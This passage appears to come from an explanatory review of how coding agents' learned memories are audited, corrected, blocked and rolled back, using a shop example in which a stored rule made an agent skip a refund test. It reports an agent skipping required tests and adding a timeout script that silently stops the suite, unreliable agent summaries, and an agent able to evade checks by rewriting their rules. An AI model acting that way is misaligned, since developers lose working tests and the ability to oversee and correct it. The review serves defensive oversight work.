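- Scope: no later step may widen where the rule applies, for example by merging it into a summary for all her projects.
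- Provenance: if the agent shortens or combines the rule, it keeps enough of the origin for someone to check the result.
- Deletion: removing the rule also removes it from skills, summaries and other copies.
- Rollback: every action keeps a link to the rules behind it, so that people can find what needs repair.

The survey classified 435 research works by the operations and properties they cover. Retrieving stored items appeared in 269, auditing in 88 and forgetting in 66. Rollback was the least common operation, appearing in 27, and none of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. Authority was the least common property, appearing in 72 works, compared with 153 for provenance.

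Most of the searches targeted governance, so the shortage isn't simply a result of looking in the wrong place. The exact counts are less certain because they show which topics a work touches on, and a work on deletion may not ensure that deletion reaches every copy. When a second coder checked 236 works, agreement was 0.82 for operations and 0.74 for properties.

The counts also cover only research. For products, the survey looked at public documentation for assistants including ChatGPT and Claude Code. Users can usually view, edit or turn off memories, but they can rarely see where a derived memory came from or which outside actions it influenced. The companies may keep such records internally, but those wouldn't help a developer investigating a skipped test.

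A small pilot in the survey shows why better retrieval won't fill the gap. It tested seven systems on nine invented situations, such as a permission withdrawn before a restart. A scoring program checked 15 duties, including recording a deletion and reporting a conflict. Three systems that stored the full text of events met seven duties each, although they retrieved that text differently. Two that reduced events to short facts met four and three, apparently because shortening removed details such as who had permission. A reference program that applied the survey's own rules met all 15, which shows only that the duties are achievable.

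The pilot used a small language model, and the survey didn't test the weaker systems with the missing fields added. Such a test would show whether these systems fail because they have nowhere to store permissions or because their design would discard that information anyway.

### Tracing a fault when nobody recorded the copying

If no trail exists, an investigator has to reconstruct one. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Yu and Cui, 2026) tests how well this works when coding agents copy functions from one another and then revise them. In most scenarios, Yu and Cui planted a fault that let one kind of request skip a confirmation step. They kept every version of each agent's code, with timestamps, but hid the record of which agents had copied from which.

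Imagine that agent D introduces the fault, A copies it from D, and C copies it from A. Agent B has independently made the same mistake. Someone finds the fault in C, and the method works backwards:

1. It finds the earliest version of C with the fault.
2. It picks the three other agents whose versions of the faulty function look most similar. From each it takes the most similar version and the first version with the fault, if there is one.
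3. It puts each of these functions into C's program and runs the result on 23 ordinary and malformed inputs, as well as the test for the fault.
4. It keeps only the functions that behave exactly like C's original, and normally chooses the earliest.
5. It repeats the search from that agent, until it finds no earlier match.

The requirement in step 4 is

φ(α[r ← v]) = φ(α)

where α is C's program, r is the faulty function, v is the candidate replacement, and φ is the full list of results. B's function has the same fault but probably handles some other input differently, so the method rejects it. If A revised the function before C copied it, D's original may no longer match C's, but it can still match A's first faulty version. That is why the search has to continue from A.

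The method identified the right agent and version, or correctly found no outside source, in 153 of 158 cases (96.8%). A simpler method that tested every version of every agent but never repeated the search got 122 right (77.2%), often stopping at an agent that had only passed the fault on. Yu and Cui had refined their method on those 158 cases, so 34 new cases are a fairer test. Their method got all 34 right, and the simpler method got 22.

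The method did less well with other faults. Five cases had a boundary error, where the code requested approval only for risks above 0.8 when it should also have done so at exactly 0.8. The method got three of these right. In the other two, an agent in the middle had made a harmless revision that happened to match an unrelated agent's code.

The most worrying result came from removing the true source's archive in the 135 cases that had an outside source. The method blamed the wrong agent in 128 cases and wrongly reported no outside source in the other seven, and the results gave no sign that an archive was missing. An investigator should therefore treat a confident match as evidence only about the available archives, which may not include the culprit's.

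The method also requires knowing which function is faulty and having a test that reproduces the fault. The scenarios had only three to seven agents, and accuracy fell to 58.9% when the shortlist had two agents instead of three, so a large company would need to check how well a shortlist works.

Yu and Cui traced code, not learned rules. If the agent had written the refund exclusion into a test script that other agents copied, their method might find the first script. R31 is an English sentence. An agent can reword it without copying it, and may follow it in one run but not the next. Matching its effects would take many sessions per candidate, whereas their method took about half a second per case.

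### How people read traces

A complete trail is useful only if people can find what they need in it. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. Most reviewed a run after it finished. They distrusted the agents' summaries, which describe actions without evidence, and wanted to see the commands and results. They also found that logs showed isolated errors but not how one step had led to another.

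VibeTrace draws a session as a diagram with failed steps in red. Its developers tested it with 20 people, who each answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done or where it had gone wrong, five using the diagram and five using an ordinary terminal log. Participants got 95% right with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question with the diagram and 100 with the log.

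The difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers wrote the questions and were testing their own system. Each question also covered only part of one session, so nobody had to connect, for example, a skipped test in November with a remark in September. Making that connection is harder because the reader may not know the earlier session exists.

In a separate study, eight experienced users tried VibeTrace on longer tasks. They typically began with the conversation, used an overview to find the relevant part of the trace, and then opened the details, instead of reading it all. An audit trail should therefore let a developer start with a question such as "Why didn't this test run?" and go straight to the rule responsible.

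VibeTrace also turns corrections into skills. One user disliked the design of a web application, so he went back to an earlier step and told the agent to settle the design with him before building anything. VibeTrace saved this as a skill, and on a similar project the agent asked about the design first. Users liked not having to repeat themselves, but Yan and colleagues say an agent that adapts to its user can become harder to predict, so they show when each skill applies and which correction it came from. They didn't test whether this helps users predict what the agent will do.

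The way VibeTrace selects skills makes the tension more serious. A language model first judges whether an experience is reusable, informative and safe. Another step predicts how much a proposed change to the skills would save in tokens, time and tool calls. If the change also passes a quality check, its score is

score = (s_tokens × s_time × s_calls)^(1/3)

where each s is the predicted saving, or zero if the change would cost more. A rule to skip the refund test could score well, because it saves all three. A correction that told the agent to run the test again would probably score zero, unless the model also counted the trouble it prevents. The safety and quality checks might catch the bad rule, but they can't rescue a good correction that costs time. A user could read the whole history of R31 and still find that the agent won't learn to stop following it.

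### Private notes or shared files

If R31 had been in a shared AGENTS.md file, a colleague might have asked when the server would be back. The essay *Coding Agents Do Not Need Personal Memory* argues that coding agents mostly need to remember things about the code, which belongs to the team. Private memories can conflict when two developers work together. A contractor's habits may carry over from one client's project to another's, and what an agent has learned may be lost when its user leaves. If memories are kept as files in the repository, the team's existing tools provide an audit log, a review process and a way to reverse changes. The essay predicts that automatic private memory will fade away.

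The best argument for private memory is that people don't write everything down. If an agent saves corrections automatically, the developer doesn't have to prepare a pull request for every small preference. Some preferences also don't belong in a team file. One developer may want long explanations because she is new to a language, while her colleague wants none.

Privacy is a reason both for and against keeping an agent's notes in a shared repository. A note there that a developer struggles with databases could embarrass her, and version control would preserve it after someone deleted the line. But if the agent keeps its notes in a private memory, she may not know what they say. *Always-On Agents* cites an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user asking. It also cites interviews with users who didn't fully understand how memory worked and wanted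 to review, edit and delete individual items. Notes hidden from colleagues still aren't private from the company that runs the agent if they are stored on its servers.

A shared rule is easier to catch than a private one, but does more harm if nobody catches it. Suppose five developers work on the shop. R31 affects one agent as a private note but five in AGENTS.md, so review would have to catch four out of five such rules just to keep the average number of affected agents at one. That catch rate may be optimistic, because about half of all pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied got only a silent approval. If review misses a shared rule, it is still easier to find later, because any colleague can open the file.

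The essay is right about rules that change what the team delivers, such as a rule to skip a test. It is less convincing about personal preferences, such as the length of explanations, which affect only the person who asked. Version control doesn't record which sessions loaded a rule, so a team that relies on it still needs session records from the harness.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Most coding agents will probably fall outside the logging rules in the EU AI Act. When the Act's requirements for high-risk systems take effect, Article 12 will require those systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both providers and the organisations that use these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but not writing software. Helping to write recruitment software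 doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, although the software may be.

A company could bring an agent within the rules by using it for a listed purpose, such as evaluating the performance of the company's developers. Six months of logs might then not be enough to explain a rule the agent has learned, because that rule can stay in use for years.

Rules for particular industries may matter more. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to record, test and approve changes to their computer systems. This requirement covers code an agent writes for those systems, but it is less clear whether a new line in the agent's memory counts as a change.

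Data protection law can conflict with the need to keep a full record. An entry that quotes a developer by name contains personal data, and under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation she can sometimes ask for it to be erased. *Always-On Agents* points out that nobody can carry out such a request if the log is designed to be unalterable. A team could keep names and quotations in a separate file so it can delete them without losing the dates and links, but R31's entry would then no longer contain the words "for now".

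## Correcting, undoing and blocking what an agent has learned

The shop's developer has now traced the double refunds to R31, the rule that led her agent to skip the refund test. She has four jobs to do, and finishing one doesn't finish the others:

| Job | In the shop | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the output | Repair the refund code | R31, so the agent may skip the test again tomorrow |
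| Correct the learned change | Replace R31 with a rule that applies only while the payment test server is offline | The faulty code and any copies of R31 |
| Restore an earlier state | Return the agent's memory to 13 September | The faulty code, while every good note since then disappears |
| Prevent the action | Refuse any merge without a passing refund test | R31, which the agent will keep trying to follow |

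A reviewer should probably block the agent's action first, because blocking works even before anyone has found the learned rule that caused it. Code review leads people to fix the output instead, because that is what they are looking at.

### From a correction to a rule

R31 was a bad record of a reasonable instruction, because the agent dropped the words "for now". TellOnce, a system by Zhou and colleagues, tries to avoid such mistakes. It works alongside Claude Code, Codex or GitHub's Copilot CLI and leaves the model's weights alone. It handles a correction in five steps:

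1. **Detection.** A model reads the user's message by itself and judges whether it might contain a lasting correction. If in doubt, it assumes that it might.
2. **Interpretation.** The model reads the recent conversation to work out what the message refers to. It must support any proposed rule with exact quotations from the user.
3. **Scope.** "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" creates no rule, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a project rule at once. If the scope is still unclear after a further search of the session, TellOnce saves nothing.
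4. **Reconciliation.** The model compares the correction with existing rules, then keeps, revises, replaces or splits one of them, or adds a new one. "Be detailed this time" leaves a stored preference for short answers alone, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it.
5. **Compilation.** The system tries to turn the rule into a check.

In a test of 192 instructions, TellOnce saved none of the 48 that applied only to the current task. It also left unsaved all 24 instructions that were unclear about when they applied, but only 18 of them when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the usual model. It accepted 113 of the 120 lasting instructions and recorded 105 of them accurately. In a smaller test of updates, it made the right change to the right rule in 13 of 16 cases. Most errors occurred in libraries with several similar rules.

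Compiling a rule has four possible results. Ordinary code can check a few simple requirements, such as a word limit. A language model judges rules that need interpretation. If no reliable check is possible, a clear rule stays as written guidance and an ambiguous one stays inactive.

The code checks cover only rules that apply everywhere, with no conditions or exceptions. A rule like "Use pnpm in this repository" would therefore need a model to judge whether the agent followed it, although a developer could enforce it with a few lines of script.

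Before TellOnce activates a check, it generates three to nine examples in which the rule is followed, is broken or doesn't apply. A separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. The check must then give the right answer on every example, and TellOnce gets up to three rounds to repair a failed proposal.

During later tasks, checks can run before an action, after the agent writes a file, and before it delivers its answer. Only a check before an action can block it. The other two can send work back for revision, up to three times per request in the main experiments. The agent can appeal a judgement once, with evidence, but a successful appeal applies only to that piece of work and leaves the rule unchanged.

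### What checks add to rules in words

Zhou and colleagues first measured the problem on 19 coding tasks drawn from one person's sessions over about two months. The tasks tested 29 preferences that the person had already explained to an agent. With no stored rules, six models followed an average of 31.6% of these preferences. With Mem0, a system that retrieves notes from past sessions, they followed 42.5%. They followed 55.0% when given all the rules in words, and 54.0% when given only the relevant ones. When the relevant rules came with explicit conditions and checks, they followed 70.1%.

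The main experiments used three simulated users with different preferences. The agents learned from their corrections, then worked on new tasks with no further corrections. One benchmark, ClawArena, gives the agent questions and jobs in a workspace that changes over time, and the tasks from MemoryArena involve planning group travel. The table gives the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference. PGMem was the best of the rival memory systems:

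| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce, relevant rules in words | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
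| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

On MemoryArena, well-chosen rules stated in words produced nearly all of the reduction. On ClawArena, adding checks produced a further reduction of 15 or 16 percentage points, which for Haiku was more than the rules had achieved. Task scores stayed about the same.

The same model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final results. An agent that revises its work until it passes Luna's checks has an advantage when Luna also scores that work, so the benefit of the checks may be smaller than measured. The tested version could also intervene more than the plugins developers can install. In the Claude Code plugin, for example, a model's judgement can only produce an alert for later.

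On coding tasks, Zhou and colleagues compared TellOnce only with an agent that had no memory between tasks. After 60 learning tasks, the average quality of the first answer on 49 new tasks rose from 36.4 to 38.2 with Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with Sol. After further conversation, TellOnce scored 58.2 against 57.6 with Luna and 68.2 against 62.8 with Sol. TellOnce also used extra computation to check and revise its work, so learning may not explain all of the gain.

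*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) starts from a context file instead of a conversation, and uses language models to turn each instruction in the file into a check. To enforce a rule about the `npm` command, for example, it puts a small program with the same name where the computer will find it before the real one. When the agent runs `npm`, the substitute applies the rule, then either passes the command on or stops it with an error that quotes the rule. Other checks search the code for forbidden patterns or trace which parts of a program depend on which.

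Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug reports from 12 Python projects, using context files that a model had written from each project's documentation. When the rules were only in the agent's context window, 67.0% of its patches had no violations, compared with 88.3% with ContextCov. The agent also fixed more bugs with ContextCov, 172 against 159, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The median task took longer with ContextCov, 240 seconds instead of 185.

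The comparison favours ContextCov because it used ContextCov's own checks to identify violations. The agent with ContextCov got up to five rounds of feedback from those checks, while the plain agent got none.

In a third version, another model criticised each patch in words, and compliance was only 50.3%. But Sharma reports the same numbers, 151 clean patches and 1.01 violations per patch, for the critic's own verdict on those patches. Two measurements would rarely match so closely, so the 50.3% may reflect the critic's opinion rather than the checks, which makes it poor evidence that criticism made the agent less compliant.

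### Rules that resist checking, and false alarms

Many rules never become checks. In a separate test of 31 clearly written rules, TellOnce found that 19 couldn't be judged reliably from what it could observe while the agent was working. It produced checks for 11 of the other 12, and eight of those passed every validation example, so about a quarter of the rules ended up with a working check.

Sometimes a checker lacks the evidence to apply a rule. To check that an edit preserves the reason for a workaround, it needs the text from before and after the edit, not just the file name. Other rules depend on what the code is for. The instructions for Microsoft's editor VS Code forbid one component from using another's storage keys, so a checker must know which component owns each key and whether the code is using it properly. ContextCov gives such rules to a language model and only warns about violations,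 because a mistaken block would stop legitimate work.

Even rules kept as text take effect only if TellOnce selects them for the task. It found 93.3% of the relevant rules in a library of 47 and 80.0% in a library of 497. When it misses a rule, the agent gets no guidance from that rule and no check runs.

ContextCov is designed to interpret ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it enforces "Use pnpm" by blocking npm, yarn and Bun everywhere, even in an old subfolder that still needs npm. When Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code, they raised 5,435 alarms. People examined a random sample of 384 and judged 318 (83%) to be correct.

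Whether that is good enough to block an action depends on the costs. If p is the chance that an alarm is correct, L is the cost of letting a real violation through, and F is the cost of a false alarm, blocking is better when

pL > (1 − p)F

At p = 0.83, blocking is worthwhile if a violation does more than about a fifth as much harm as a false alarm. But p could be much lower during ordinary work. If a check catches every violation but wrongly flags 1% of harmless commands, and one command in 1,000 breaks the rule, only about 9% of the alarms will be correct. Blocking is then worthwhile only if a violation does at least ten times as much harm as a false alarm, which could easily be true of a command that deletes customer data but not of a misplaced bracket.

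The shop's new merge check has a drawback too, because nobody will be able to merge anything if the payment server goes offline again. That may be acceptable for a day, but the developer should decide in advance who can make an exception.

Sharma sees false alarms as useful because they show that the instruction needs more precise wording, and suggests that the agent could propose it. This is reasonable if a person approves the change. Without that approval, an agent could get past any block by rewriting the rule behind it.

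Blocking may also prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. In pylint, the project with the most checks, the agent fixed three of six bugs without ContextCov and none with it. Six bugs are too few to show that the checks caused the difference, but teams should watch for a similar drop.

Turning a rule into a check enforces it more reliably, which does more harm if the rule is wrong. If the harness had compiled R31 into a check, the agent could not have run the refund test even when it saw the need. Anyone who corrects a rule therefore has to update its check too. ContextCov identifies each instruction by its text and position in the file, so it regenerates the affected check when someone edits an instruction.

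### Deciding what enters memory

The harness could have stopped R31 before the agent used it. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) argues that software between the agent and its memory store should decide whether to add each proposed memory, update an existing one, merge the two, replace the old one, quarantine the new one, or reject it.

A note that the project has moved to Bun should replace the pnpm note, and two notes about the same lock file can be merged into one. R31 belonged in quarantine, where the agent couldn't use it until the developer confirmed it.

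Jayaram and colleagues have not yet built most of these controls. Their software generalises lessons, groups similar ones and combines them, but they list approval rules and rollback points as future work. With the software's memory, an agent using GPT-4.1 completed 73.2% of the tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps, up from 69.6% without it. The test didn't cover quarantine or rejection.

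Making lessons more general is also risky. The software removes details such as the name of a particular playlist so that a lesson can help with other playlists. The same step could turn R31 from "skip the refund test" into "skip a test that times out", which would spread the mistake to the rest of the program.

A sensible new memory can still break something that used to work. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call this harness-level forgetting, because the agent loses an ability while its model stays the same. They keep a set of earlier cases hidden from the agent and accept an update only if it passes three tests:

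Δ ≥ δ, D ≤ B and v = 1

Δ is the improvement on the current task and δ is the minimum required. D is the number of saved cases that the current agent solves and the updated one fails, and B is the number of such losses allowed. The last condition, v = 1, means that the updated agent still produces valid output.

The researchers varied B while an agent learned four kinds of question answering in turn. Forgetting is the average drop from an earlier task's best score to its final one:

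| Losses allowed per update | Final average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39% |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22% |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00% |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45% |

Strict limits reduced forgetting. Some forgetting remained even when no losses were allowed, because the 80 saved cases for each earlier task didn't cover everything the agent had been able to do. Allowing one loss gave the best final score, but Kang and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs, so a lead of one or two points may be due to chance.

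None of their tasks involved programming. In a simulated household and in the game Minecraft, testing an update could change the environment, so a language model judged the update from past records instead of rerunning old cases. Old cases are easier to rerun for coding agents because a team can usually restore an old copy of a repository and repeat the task. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* describes a similar safeguard for command-line work.

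One method tested in that 2026 paper rejects any harness change that improves results on new tasks by breaking something that worked before.

The choice of saved cases matters as much as the limit. A case that checks only whether the refund code works would not have caught R31, because an agent can write correct code and still skip the test. The case would have to check that the agent ran the test. A team worried about drift could also save requests that the agent should refuse and situations in which it should ask first.

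Some bad lessons will get through any such gate. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a misleading lesson can spread errors each time the agent retrieves it, and proposes using feedback from later tasks to revise the lesson.

### Returning to an earlier memory

If a developer can't tell which notes are bad, she may prefer to restore the whole memory from a time when the agent behaved well. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a complete copy of the memory every time the agent writes to it. The user can then ask in plain language to go back, for example to "before the Paris trip conversation".

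ChronoMem keeps a short description of what changed in each version. It searches these descriptions by keyword and by meaning, and combines the two rankings with

score(v) = 1 / (60 + r_keyword) + 1 / (60 + r_meaning)

where each r is the version's position in one of the rankings. A version that comes third by keyword and second by meaning scores 0.0320, slightly more than one that comes first and fifth, which scores 0.0318. Another model then reorders the best candidates, and ChronoMem restores the top one.

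It usually restores the wrong version. It chose the right one in 20.5% of cases on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, and in 33.4% on MemoryAgentBench. Showing the user five candidates would help only partly, since the top five included the right version in 38.9% of cases on LoCoMo and 60.2% on MemoryAgentBench. The test requests left out dates and version numbers, so a developer who knows from her audit trail that the trouble began on 14 September could do much better by choosing the version herself.

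When ChronoMem restores a version, it deletes the later ones. If it picks a version that is too old, the user loses good memories along with the bad ones. A safer design would show the proposed version and keep the later ones until the user had checked the result.

Restoring a version worked better than asking the model to disregard what came later. On the LoCoMo benchmark, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1 out of 100 after a rollback. It scored 19.3 when given the full history and told to answer as if the later part had never happened, and 28.9 when it searched the history for relevant pieces. None of these scores is high, and Su and colleagues tested conversations, not coding.

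For the shop, going back to 13 September would remove R31 but also seven weeks of useful notes. The developer knows which rule is at fault, so she would do better to correct it and keep the rest.

### What a rollback leaves behind

If she restores the memory of 13 September anyway, the faulty refund code will still be in the program, and some customers will still have money they shouldn't have. Su and colleagues don't try to undo effects outside the memory. The developer will have to repair the code, settle the refunds, and run the refund test on whatever the other 60 sessions changed.

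The agent may have drawn further lessons while R31 was in force. Without the refund test, the test suite always finished within 90 seconds, so in October the agent wrote a script that stops any test run after two minutes. The script is part of the repository, so restoring the memory doesn't affect it. When the refund test returns, the suite takes three minutes and the script stops it before it finishes. The script doesn't mention refunds, so a search for the rule's wording would miss it, and the developer would have to look through everything the agent wrote in sessions that loaded R31.

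A colleague's agent read R31 in a handover note and saved its own version on his machine. Her rollback can't remove that copy. If his agent later adds the rule to the shared AGENTS.md file, her agent will load it again the next morning, and she may think the rollback failed. She needs to ask her colleagues to search their agents' notes for copies.

The developer cannot change the model's weights. If the provider trained a new model on sessions in which agents skipped slow tests and users accepted the work, restoring her agent's memory would not change what that model had learned. She can still keep the check that blocks a merge without a passing refund test, and that check works the same way whichever model her agent uses.
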